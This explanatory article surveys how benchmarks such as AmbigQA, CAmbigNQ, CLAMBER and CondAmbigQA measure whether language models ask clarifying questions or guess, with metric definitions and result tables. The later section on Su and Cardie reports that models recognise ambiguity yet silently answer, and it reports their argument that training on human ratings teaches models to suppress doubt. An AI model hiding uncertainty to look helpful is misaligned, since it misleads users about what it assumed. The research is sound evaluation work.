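# Evaluating when language models should ask clarifying questions instead of guessing

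## What is measured when a language model asks instead of guessing?

People often give language models unclear or incomplete requests. The model can guess what the user means and answer, or it can first ask a clarifying question to find out. Researchers have built many tests of this choice because either option can go wrong. A guess may lead the model to answer a different question from the one the user meant, while asking too readily wastes people's time and may teach them to ignore the model's questions.

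The request "How many goals did Ronaldo score for his country?" is ambiguous because two famous footballers go by that name. The Brazilian striker scored 62 for Brazil, and Cristiano Ronaldo scored 146 for Portugal. A model that replies "The Brazilian Ronaldo or Cristiano Ronaldo?" has asked a good question, since it needs only a one-word reply to know which number to give. If the user means the Brazilian, a model that answers "62" without asking has guessed and got lucky. A model that answers "146" has guessed wrong, and if it gives only the number, the user may never find out. Both guesses rest on a silent assumption, which is a choice of reading that the model doesn't tell the user about. If the request were "Did Ronaldo ever play for Real Madrid?", asking which Ronaldo would be unnecessary, because the answer is yes for both men.

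On any single request, a test that scores only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a good question, so testers also score the decision to ask. Guessing does lower the score over many users. If half of them mean one player and half mean the other, a model that always answers 146 is wrong half the time.

### Ambiguous, underspecified or simply unknown

An ambiguous request has two or more plausible readings that lead to different correct responses. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, write this as |A(q)| > 1, where A(q) is the set of valid solutions to a query q. Their example is a query about "seniority", which could mean age, rank or joining date. A reading that is possible but unlikely doesn't make a request ambiguous. Zhang and Choi (2023) point out in *Clarify When Necessary* that "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia,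 but typically does not, so asking which Boston is meant would be unnecessary.

An underspecified request leaves out information needed to do what the user wants. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) gives the example "find me a shirt", which leaves out the colour and size, although none of its words has two meanings. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines a coding task as underspecified when missing information would keep an expert from producing a successful solution.

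Ambiguous and missing information are hard to separate, and "How many goals did Ronaldo score?" can be described either way, since the user has not said which Ronaldo or whether club goals count. Many researchers use one word for both problems, but *AM-Bench* (2026) tests them separately. In each of its six conditions, a task's goal, context or constraint is either ambiguous or missing. It tested 20 combinations of model and harness (the software that gives a model its tools). When the constraint was ambiguous, success rates varied between models, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. When the constraint was missing, they did not vary at all, probably because every combination failed. A model can guess the right one of two readings by luck, but it is very unlikely to guess a constraint that the user never mentioned.

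Neither problem is the same as not knowing a fact. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer, and connect them in one formula:

P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) × P(d | q)

Here q is the question, a is an answer, and the sum runs over the possible readings d. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to Cristiano Ronaldo and 40% to the Brazilian Ronaldo, and recalls Cristiano's total correctly 90% of the time but the Brazilian's only 50% of the time. It will then answer 146 with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and 62 with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The remaining 0.26 goes to wrong numbers. If the model asks and the user replies "the Brazilian", the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.20 to 0.50, and no clarifying question will raise it further. The remaining errors come from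 a lack of knowledge, which the model can address by looking the number up or admitting that it doesn't know it.

Even a perfect clarification may barely improve a model's accuracy. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on search questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators had marked the ambiguous ones, and on versions with the ambiguity already resolved. The resolved versions raised accuracy from 59.1% to 68.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 33.1% to 33.7% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

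A model can also miss an ambiguity because it lacks the knowledge to see it. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model that knows only one of the films sees only one answer. They call the set of readings that the question allows "world ambiguity" and the part that a given model can answer "model ambiguity", and they argue that whether a model should ask depends on model ambiguity. This standard doesn't penalize a model for failing to ask about a film it doesn't know, but a user who meant the 1967 film may still be told "Scarlett Johansson". Most existing work treats ambiguity as a property of the request, whatever the model knows, so some of the failures to ask in the results come from missing knowledge rather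 than a tendency to guess.

### The two-by-two table

The simplest test records whether each request needed a clarifying question and whether the model asked one, which gives four possible outcomes. The numbers in the table are for a hypothetical model that received 100 requests, 40 of them unclear.

| | Model asked | Model did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Question needed | True positive: 24 | False negative (missed question): 16 |
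| Question not needed | False positive (unnecessary question): 6 | True negative: 54 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Definition | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all requests on which the model chose rightly | 78 / 100 = 78% |
| False-positive rate | Share of clear requests on which it asked | 6 / 60 = 10% |
| False-negative rate | Share of unclear requests on which it did not ask | 16 / 40 = 40% |
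| Precision | Share of its questions that the request needed | 24 / 30 = 80% |
| Recall | Share of needed questions that it asked | 24 / 40 = 60% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 69% |

Matsnev scores an agent by comparing whether it asked for clarification with a label for whether the task was underspecified. A request at any step of the task counts as asking.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a low value of either lowers it. But it ignores true negatives, so a model that always asks can still score fairly well. A model that asked about every one of the 100 requests would have a precision of 40%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 57%, not far below the 69% of the model that asked selectively. On a test where half the tasks are underspecified, as in Matsnev's, constant asking scores 67%. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for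 constant asking on the same test.

Precision and accuracy also depend on the mix of requests. If only 10 of the 100 requests are unclear, the same invented model, with the same two error rates, asks 6 needed questions and 9 unnecessary ones. Its precision falls from 80% to 40%, while its accuracy rises to 87%.

Accuracy has a different weakness. It doesn't distinguish between asking unnecessary questions and failing to ask necessary ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents a random mixture of complete and incomplete tasks and told them that asking questions was critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and its accuracy was 50%. Llama 3.1 70B asked on 93% of the complete tasks and 94% of the incomplete ones, and its accuracy was 52%. These are older models, but the same arithmetic applies to any model.

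A more accurate system can still make the worse mistake. *CLARA* (2026) describes two systems that handle plain-language queries about cancer genomics. The standalone machine-learning system was much more accurate, but it failed to ask about one query whose result depended on how it was interpreted. The other system, CLARA, missed no such query but asked unnecessarily about 13 others. Which system is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

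The share of vague instructions on which a model asks a question is its recall. This rate is not enough by itself because it leaves out what the model does with clear instructions. In the comparison of methods in *CLEAT* (2026), some methods asked at similar rates on vague instructions but differed substantially in how often they correctly judged whether to ask.

Zhang and Choi argue that the right amount of asking depends on the stakes and the user's patience, so they reject the yes-or-no framing. They have the model rank requests by how much a clarification would help, then let it ask about a fixed percentage of them. Much of the later work still scores asking as a yes-or-no decision, probably because that is simple to compute.

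### The four parts of a test

Any test of this kind needs a request, a label for whether a question was needed, a user who replies, and a scorer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues built a coding test with all four, starting from 500 real software issues that human annotators had judged complete. They had GPT-4o write a shortened version of each issue with much of the detail removed. The agent receives either the original or the shortened version as its request, and they label a question as needed only for the shortened one. GPT-4o also plays the user. It has the full issue and replies "I don't have that information" when the issue does not contain the answer. To score the agent, the researchers check whether it asked anything in its first three turns and, in a separate experiment, run the project's own software tests on the finished code.

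Each part can distort the result. A strong programmer can sometimes reproduce the error and work out the missing detail from the code, which makes the label "question needed" wrong. A simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. Some testers therefore discard much of their material before testing. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep a request only if its ambiguity is visible in the wording, no single reading overwhelmingly dominates, and clarification would change the final answer. These and other checks left 4,836 of the 7,220 records in their largest source.

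### Noticing, asking and using the reply

To produce a good final result, a model must detect that information is missing, ask a question that targets it, and use the reply. Zhang and Choi separated these three abilities in 2023, and later work on agents divides them in much the same way.

Research on search engines first measured how well systems choose which clarifying question to ask. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset called Qulac. Paid workers wrote clarifying questions for 198 search topics, which covered 762 more specific things a searcher might want, and then supplied over 10,000 question-and-answer pairs. A question was good if it improved the search results, and one ideally chosen question raised the precision of the top result by more than 170%. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva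 and colleagues, 2020) describes the ClariQ contest, in which systems again picked the best question from a bank but also had to score how much each request needed clarifying, from 1 to 4. Later work focused on whether to ask at all.

Current models can be much better at asking good questions than at noticing when to ask. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested models on 211 web-search tasks with ambiguities planted along the way. Qwen3.6-Max had an F1 of 16.0% for detecting the ambiguities, but 94.7% of the questions it asked were good. It asked only 0.07 questions per task on average, so the second figure is based on perhaps fifteen or twenty questions. But when the instructions warned of possible ambiguity, it asked six times as often, and 90.8% of its questions were still good.

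*ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding agents, describes agents that detect a problem but then ask something like "Can you provide more details?", to which the simulated user has no specific reply. Such a question still counts as a true positive in the two-by-two table, so testers who want to know whether it was useful have to grade that separately.

A model may recognise an ambiguity when asked about it directly, yet still answer the original question without mentioning it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) calls recognising the ambiguity "ambiguity awareness" and acting on it "clarification behaviour", which includes explicitly refusing to answer without more information. A stated assumption, such as "146, assuming you mean Cristiano Ronaldo", is harder to classify, and the table has no cell for it. The user can see the model's choice and correct it. *ClarEval* treats an agent that announces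 "I will assume the data is sorted" as having bypassed clarification, which may be right for a long coding job. It seems harsh for the Ronaldo question, because correcting the assumption takes the user no more effort than answering a question would have.

To test whether a model can use the reply, researchers try to remove the need for the other two abilities. Zhang and Choi gave models a clarifying question and the user's answer, then had them choose between two French translations of an ambiguous English sentence. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 85.8%, while Llama 2 13B Chat's fell from 50.0% to 40.9%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues made interaction compulsory, but their agents still had to write their own questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the complete issue, and Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%.

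## How do tests built from ambiguous factual questions work?

Many tests of clarification reuse the search queries in *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020). The original task was to find and list every plausible answer to an ambiguous question, without asking the user anything. Other researchers later added clarifying questions to the data and used it to test whether models ask them.

### Listing every plausible answer

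The queries come from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia. When several annotators answered the same test question, pairs of them agreed only 49% of the time, largely because many questions were ambiguous. Earlier researchers, however, had treated each question as having one right answer.

Min and colleagues hired crowdworkers to annotate 14,042 of these questions again. Each worker searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to a question. A worker who found more than one rewrote the question for each answer, changing as few words as possible, so that every rewrite had a single answer. For the roughly 4,000 questions in the development and test sets, two workers did this independently, and a third reviewed and corrected their work unless their answers matched exactly.

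The review mattered because ambiguities are easy to miss. The first two workers' answers, scored against each other, had an F1 of only 60.8%. After the review, the workers' answers agreed with those of two of the researchers at 89.0% on a sample of 50 questions. More than half of the development and test questions had several answers, compared with 47% of the training questions, which only one worker had annotated. The training figure is probably lower because a lone worker missed some answers.

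The entry for "Where was snow white and the huntsman filmed?" has three rewrites, each with its own answer. The answer is Marloes Sands Beach for the rewrite about the beach scenes, the United Kingdom for the one about principal photography, and Gateholm Island for the one about the castle. A system receives only the original question and must produce both the rewrites and their answers.

Each pair of answer and rewrite gets a correctness score c. It is 0 if the answer is not in the reference list. Otherwise it equals the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the system's rewrite and the annotators' rewrite. For m predicted pairs and n reference pairs:

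precision = Σc / m

recall = Σc / n

F1 is again the harmonic mean of the two. Min and colleagues reported three versions, which differ in how they measure similarity:

- F1-ans ignores the rewrites and gives every right answer a similarity of 1.
- F1-BLEU uses BLEU, a standard measure of how many word sequences two texts share.
- F1-EDIT-F1 compares only the words that each rewrite adds to the original question or removes from it.

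On the Snow White question, the main system found the United Kingdom and Marloes Sands Beach but missed Gateholm Island. Its answer precision was 2/2 and its recall 2/3, giving an F1-ans of 0.80. Its F1-EDIT-F1 was only 0.69, partly because it wrote "mostly" where the annotators had written "predominantly". BLEU was misleading because a good rewrite changes few words. With the right answers supplied, a program that repeated the original question unchanged scored 47.4% on F1-BLEU, ahead of the trained model's 40.1%, but 0% on F1-EDIT-F1.

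The best system of 2020 had an F1-ans of 35.9% on the test set. A simpler system first judged from the wording alone whether a question was ambiguous. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label. The wording often doesn't reveal the ambiguity. "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" looks clear, but it has two possible answers because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. In a sample of 100 entries, 39% were unclear about which event the user meant. Only 23% involved a name shared by several people or things, as in the Ronaldo question.

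Min and colleagues chose to list the answers instead of asking clarifying questions, because a list gives a complete answer at once and a question would prolong the user's search. That seems right for the Snow White question. The beach and the island are both in the United Kingdom, so the three answers do not conflict, and reading them takes no longer than replying to a question. AmbigQA's label means only that annotators found several answers, so it does not establish whether a system should ask, and some of the labels are open to dispute.

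### Turning the list into a question

*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rewrites with a single clarifying question, because a list of answers is less convenient on a small screen or through a voice assistant. Its dataset, CAmbigNQ, contains 5,653 of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, drafted the clarifying questions from the rewrites, and human editors changed 72% of the drafts. Nearly all the clarifying questions name a category and then list the options. For "When did the £20 note come out?", InstructGPT drafted "Which series: F, or E?" and an editor corrected this to "Which series: F, E variant, or E?"

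To find out whether people want such questions, the researchers had three annotators compare the clarifying question with the full list of answers for each of 100 ambiguous queries. The majority preferred the clarifying question for 59 queries and the list for 33. But the annotators were judging examples and didn't need the answers themselves. Someone who wants to know when a banknote came out may not know which series it belongs to, and so couldn't answer a clarifying question about it.

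CAmbigNQ divides the work into three tasks.

| Task | What the system must do | Main metric | Best F1 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect ambiguity | Classify a question as ambiguous or clear | F1 on the label | 61.3% |
| Write the question | Produce a category and a set of options | F1 on the options, by text overlap with the reference options | 25.1% |
| Answer after the reply | Give an answer for each option | F1 against the reference answers | 40.5% |

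The system detected ambiguous questions with 63.9% accuracy, 61.9% precision and 60.7% recall, which gives an F1 of about 61%. These figures imply that about 47% of the questions were ambiguous, so a system that called every question ambiguous would have had a higher F1, about 64%.

For the second task, the metric pairs each generated option with at most one reference option and measures how much text they share. It also compares the category and the whole question with the reference. These comparisons penalise good questions that are worded differently from the reference. For "Who is the current chairman of African Union commission?" the reference is "Which chairman: 4th, 3rd, or 2nd?" A model wrote "Which chairman: 2017 or 2012?", which the metric scored as wrong, although the fourth chairman took office in 2017 and the third in 2012. Neither question makes much sense to a user who has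 just asked for the current chairman. The options probably come from AmbigQA, whose annotators rewrote time-dependent questions for up to three of the most recent events before 2018.

The third task comes closer to measuring whether a clarifying question is useful. A program simulates the user's choice by adding each option in turn to the original question, and a question-answering model answers every version. The F1 was 55.8% with the human-edited clarifying questions, about 15 points higher than with the generated ones, so better questions did lead to better answers. Many answers were still wrong, partly because the answering model often gave the same answer to different options. When Lee and colleagues ran all three tasks in sequence, so that mistakes carried over from one to the next, the F1 fell to 27.3%.

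### Sorting requests by what makes them unclear

AmbigQA and CAmbigNQ contain only factual search queries. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of unclear requests, sorted into eight categories to find out which kinds models handle worst. The categories fall into three groups. "Epistemic misalignment" covers requests that clash with what the model knows or can infer. "Linguistic ambiguity" covers words and sentences with several meanings. "Aleatoric output" covers clearly worded requests whose answer depends on a missing detail.

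| Group | Category | Example | What the model should find out | Ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic misalignment | Unfamiliar | "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast." | Which real product the user has in mind | 684 |
| Epistemic misalignment | Contradiction | A sorting task whose examples fit two different rules | Which rule applies | 600 |
| Linguistic ambiguity | Lexical | "Tell me about the source of Nile." | Whether this means the river or a board game | 815 |
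| Linguistic ambiguity | Semantic | "When did he land on the moon?" | Who "he" is | 400 |
| Aleatoric output | Who | "Suggest me some gifts for my mother." | What the mother likes | 762 |
| Aleatoric output | When | "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" | Which year's tournament | 779 |
| Aleatoric output | Where | "Tell me how to reach New York." | Where the journey starts | 487 |
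| Aleatoric output | What | "Real name of gwen stacy in spiderman?" | Whether this means the actress or the character | 1,255 |

In the sorting task, the model must mark a sentence X if it contains something from a hidden category, and Y otherwise. In the examples, a sentence about a critic in a restaurant is marked X and one about a butterfly in a river is marked Y, so the hidden category could be "human" or "indoor location". The model must then mark a sentence about a boar in a theatre. The examples don't determine the answer, because this sentence has an indoor location but no human.

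CLAMBER has 12,134 items, including the clear requests, and most are adapted from existing datasets. The four aleatoric categories come from AmbigQA and from Dolly, a collection of instructions for training chat models. Zhang and colleagues took the clarifying questions for the AmbigQA items from CAmbigNQ. The unfamiliar category uses invented organisms, so no model can have learned about them in training. GPT-4 wrote the lexical items around names and words with several meanings. Five language experts then checked the labels and the clarifying questions. Two of the researchers reviewed 400 finished items and judged 92.4% of the labels correct.

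Some of CLAMBER's categories fit the idea of ambiguity better than others. A user who asks about the habitat of the invented "inyidiidae" has one thing in mind, but the model has no information about it. Saying so would be as good a reply as asking for more information. The semantic category includes a question about who asked for food in "Matthew bought Joshua a pizza after he asked for more food". CLAMBER labels this ambiguous, but many readers will assume that it was Joshua.

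### Choosing between an answer and a question

In CLAMBER's detection task, the prompt tells the model either to answer or to ask a clarifying question. The reply must start with "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is", so a program can read the model's choice from the opening words and compare it with the label. Later papers have reused the method, including *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025).

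Zhang and colleagues tested five models on a sample of 3,600 items. They tried four kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, an instruction to analyse the ambiguity step by step before deciding, two worked examples, and a combination of examples and analysis. The table shows accuracy averaged over three wordings of each kind.

| Model | Plain instruction | Step by step | Two examples | Two examples, step by step |
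|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.3% | 57.4% | 51.7% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 50.4% | 53.1% | 46.7% | 54.9% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 55.5% | 51.0% | 46.6% | 52.2% |
| Llama 2 13B Instruct | 45.7% | 45.6% | 47.1% | 46.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 50.6% | 54.8% | 50.3% | 53.5% |

These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. None of the five did much better than a coin toss. Step-by-step analysis helped three of them and clearly hurt Llama 2 13B Chat. Giving the models two examples made four of them worse, and GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about twelve to do better than it did with none.

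Zhang and colleagues attributed part of the damage to overconfidence. They estimated each model's confidence from how consistently it repeated its choice, and measured the average gap between that confidence and its accuracy. Step-by-step analysis widened the gap from 28 to 45 percentage points for Llama 2 13B Chat but narrowed it from 30 to 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

In CLAMBER, Zhang and colleagues calculated one F1 score for the ambiguous requests and another for the clear ones, then averaged the two, weighting each by its number of requests. On an even mix, a model that always asks scores 33% by this method, compared with 67% by the usual F1 from the two-by-two table. Llama 2 70B Chat, given a plain instruction, scored 34%. It asked about almost everything, as the other smaller models tended to do.

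*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) reports the opposite tendency in GPT-4o on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Given a similar choice, the model asked for clarification on only 15% of the ambiguous questions and answered 96% of the clear ones directly.

The results by category can mislead too. With step-by-step analysis, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 74% of the lexical items, 54% of the semantic ones and 42% of the contradictions. Each of the four aleatoric categories combined 200 ambiguous requests with the same 800 clear ones, so a model that never asked would have scored 80%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 63% and 66% on these categories, which Zhang and colleagues took as a strength, and Llama 2 70B Chat scored about 22%. Llama scored so much lower mostly because it asked far more often.

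CLAMBER's other task tests the clarifying questions that models write. Zhang and colleagues compared each one with a reference question using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, and had people judge whether it would help resolve the ambiguity. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best, with 53% of its questions judged helpful when it was given examples and reasoned step by step. The researchers then sorted 400 of its unhelpful questions by what was wrong with them. Some were too vague. For "What is the impact of being thrown?", the reference question asks whether "thrown" means physically thrown or confused, but the model wrote "Being thrown in what context or situation?" In the aleatoric categories, about half of the unhelpful questions were about the wrong thing.

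Newer models have improved less on CLAMBER than one might expect. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) tested seven of them without special training and found accuracies from 53% for Qwen3-8B to 62% for Qwen3-14B. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored 58%, and a model the researchers trained to clarify scored 65%. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the figures don't show how much the best systems have improved. Qwen3-32B scored 58% on CLAMBER but 77% on another set of clear and unclear requests, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from CLAMBER's labels and categories.

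### Spelling out the condition behind each answer

AmbigQA's rewrites show that a question has several answers, but often don't explain why. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds the explanation in the form of conditions, which it defines as sets of contextual constraints that must hold for an answer to be correct. Its example is "When did the US leave the gold standard?" The answer is 1933 if leaving means that people could no longer convert dollars to gold at home, 1968 if it means ending the legal requirement to hold gold reserves behind the currency, and 1971 if it means ending international convertibility.

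CondAmbigQA contains 2,000 questions derived from AmbigQA. Each entry has a question, a set of Wikipedia passages, and a list of conditions, each with its own answer and supporting citations. For example, "When did the show Last Man Standing start?" has two conditions. For the original run on ABC, the answer is 11 October 2011, and for the show's return on Fox, it is 28 September 2018.

To build the dataset, Li and colleagues first had GPT-4o remove questions whose different readings didn't meaningfully change the answer. GPT-4o then drafted the conditions, answers and citations, and six annotators reviewed them. The annotators accepted 40% of the entries as first drafted and 85% after two further rounds of feedback. This was much cheaper than writing everything by hand, but the reference conditions began as GPT-4o's reading of the passages, and GPT-4o was also one of the models tested.

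The model being tested receives the question and the passages. It must state the conditions, answer under each one and cite its sources. A judge model scores the conditions and the answers from 0 to 1 against the reference. The citation score is the share of the model's citations that also appear in the reference. GPT-4o scored 0.55 for conditions, 0.56 for answers and 0.88 for citations. Six smaller open models averaged 0.22, 0.26 and 0.36 on the same three measures.

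Li and colleagues also varied how much help the models had. GPT-4o's answer score was 0.26 when it answered from the passages without stating any conditions, 0.56 when it worked out the conditions itself, and 0.57 when it received the reference conditions. The smaller Qwen2.5 scored 0.11, 0.29 and 0.40, so receiving the reference conditions helped it more. Part of the rise probably comes from the format, because the reference contains several answers, the judge penalises omissions, and only the prompts with conditions include an instruction to give an answer for each one.

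A good clarifying question would have to settle which condition applies, but CondAmbigQA doesn't require the model to ask one. A model does well by giving all three dates for the gold standard and explaining each. This is Min and colleagues' original solution with the reasons added, and for a question like this it may serve the user better than asking "Which event do you mean?"

### One turn and no price for a wrong guess

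These tests are good for comparing models on whether they decide to ask, because they cover thousands of requests, use the same labels for every model, and have no simulated user who could distort the result. But they measure that decision under particular instructions. CLAMBER's prompt offers a clarifying question as one of two possible replies, while *Knowing but Not Showing* reports that models almost always answer AmbigQA questions directly when the prompt doesn't offer that option.

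The two permitted openings also exclude other sensible replies. A model could answer the Harry Potter question with "16 November 2001 in cinemas, after a premiere on 4 November", which gives both dates the user might have wanted, but CLAMBER's scoring would count this as a failure to ask a clarifying question.

The exchange also ends too early to show what a clarifying question achieves. In CLAMBER, nobody replies to the model's question. In CAmbigNQ, the reply is always one of the listed options, so the user never says "I don't know" or mentions something the options left out. Some researchers have since built longer conversations from the same data.

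Answering without asking for clarification is also less risky for factual questions than for longer tasks. Most of the answers are short, so a model can list several, and a user who gets the wrong one can ask again within seconds. A model that spends an hour writing software can't build a version for every interpretation, and a wrong assumption can waste that hour. CLAMBER's accuracy score doesn't reflect these differences.

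## Do models that recognise an ambiguity ask about it?

A model that answers an ambiguous question without comment may have missed the ambiguity, or may be able to recognise it but answer anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026), Su and Cardie tried to distinguish these cases by giving the same models the same questions in two ways.

### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, whose annotators had found several answers to 575 of them and one answer to the other 425. They tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. In the first run, the models responded to the questions. In the second, a prompt explained what makes a question ambiguous, and the models had to judge whether each question was ambiguous and list its interpretations. GPT-5 nano then recorded whether each reply from the first run contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying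 question.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Clear questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
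| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and about 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge them. None asked about more than 5% of them when answering, and refusals were rarer still. Su and Cardie don't report how often a model asked about the particular questions it had judged ambiguous, but the totals show a gap. GPT-4.1 correctly judged about 434 questions to be ambiguous and asked about only two, so it recognised at least 432 ambiguous questions that it didn't ask about.

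Some of these judgements are too unreliable to count as knowing, though. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so its judgements barely distinguished the two. GPT-4.1 did better, but if it had asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous, about 220 of its 654 clarifying questions would have been unnecessary. That is a precision of 66%, compared with 57.5% for asking every time. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in AmbigQA's labels.

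A model can also be right that a question is ambiguous but wrong about why. Compared with people, the models too often attributed the ambiguity to a name shared by several things and too rarely to an unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be asking for a continent or a battle. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) found a similar problem when the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on descriptions of research ideas. The model labelled 67.5% of the real-world descriptions correctly, but when asked to identify the gap that would block a programmer, it matched the annotated gap only 16.0% of the time.

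Newer models may at least mistake fewer clear questions for ambiguous ones. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, in a basic configuration, detected 88% of ambiguous health queries and wrongly flagged 12% of the clear ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 77% and 16%. But health queries that lack details about the patient may be easier to judge than AmbigQA's questions.

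Su and Cardie repeated their tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on the clear questions and from 46% to 55% on the ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. Six of the ten models also became worse at recognising ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question is answerable, but a passage about the 1967 *Jungle Book* doesn't show which film the user meant. More searching may not help either. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes a test by Tencent and Tsinghua University in which agents that searched repeatedly often did worse than agents that guessed.

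### Why models answer anyway

Su and Cardie blame training. They argue that human raters reward replies that seem helpful, so models learn not to express doubt if it doesn't earn a high reward. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A test could compare a model before and after training on human ratings, or check whether the reward model scores a clarifying question below a guess. *CLEAT* reports that an agent trained to clarify asked on 85.6% of vague instructions. Training can therefore teach an agent to ask, but this result doesn't show that earlier training suppressed asking.

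The instructions may explain much of the gap. Su and Cardie's prompt told models to answer the question, and GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 0.3% of the ambiguous questions. In another test, ClarifyMT-Bench, the prompt told models to ask when a request was unclear, and GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 78% of the ambiguous requests. The tests also used different requests, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

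The judging prompt may also create the awareness it is meant to measure. A model that finds a second reading when told to list interpretations may never have considered it while answering. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) used internal activations to study what models represent before they reply to impossible maths and coding questions, such as computing cot(−540°), which is undefined. It found a pattern that separated answerable from impossible questions before the model had written anything. This pattern was almost unrelated to the one behind refusals of harmful requests, and strengthening or weakening it changed how often models acknowledged that a question was invalid. So a model can detect a problem and still answer. It is less clear whether this is true of ambiguity, because an ambiguous question has too many answers rather than none.

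### Replies that are neither a plain answer nor a plain question

Su and Cardie's judge model could give a reply several labels. An answer followed by a clarifying question counted as both answering and asking. But it had no label for a stated assumption, so "146, assuming you mean Cristiano Ronaldo" counted only as an answer.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) adapted this scheme for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. They removed details such as the time period or a technical term from research queries, then had a judge model give each run exactly one label. "Ask" means the agent asked for clarification before or instead of giving a full answer. "Assume" means it acknowledged the ambiguity, stated an interpretation and continued. "Unaware" means it showed no sign of noticing the ambiguity. The table applies both schemes,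 and CLAMBER's two fixed openings, to possible replies to the Ronaldo question.

| Reply | Su and Cardie | Wen and colleagues | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| "146." | Answered | Unaware | Answer |
| "146, assuming you mean Cristiano Ronaldo." | Answered | Assume | Answer |
| "146 for Cristiano, 62 for the Brazilian." | Answered | Assume | Answer |
| "146. Or did you mean the Brazilian?" | Answered and asked | No clear fit | Answer |
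| "Which Ronaldo do you mean?" | Asked | Ask | Clarifying question |

In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), when a query has only two or three plausible readings, the reference "clarification response" lists each one with a brief description or answer. The third reply, which gives both totals, would therefore count as clarifying by that standard, although it would count as answering by Su and Cardie's.

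The choice of scoring rule can change which system looks better. On the vaguest queries in one of Wen and colleagues' three benchmarks, an agent called DR Tulu-8B asked for clarification in 1.0% of runs and stated an assumption in 51.0%. GPT-5.4, using the same tools, asked in 12.6% and stated an assumption in 32.6%. GPT-5.4 therefore scores higher if only questions count, but DR Tulu-8B leads by 52.0% to 45.2% if any acknowledgement of the ambiguity counts.

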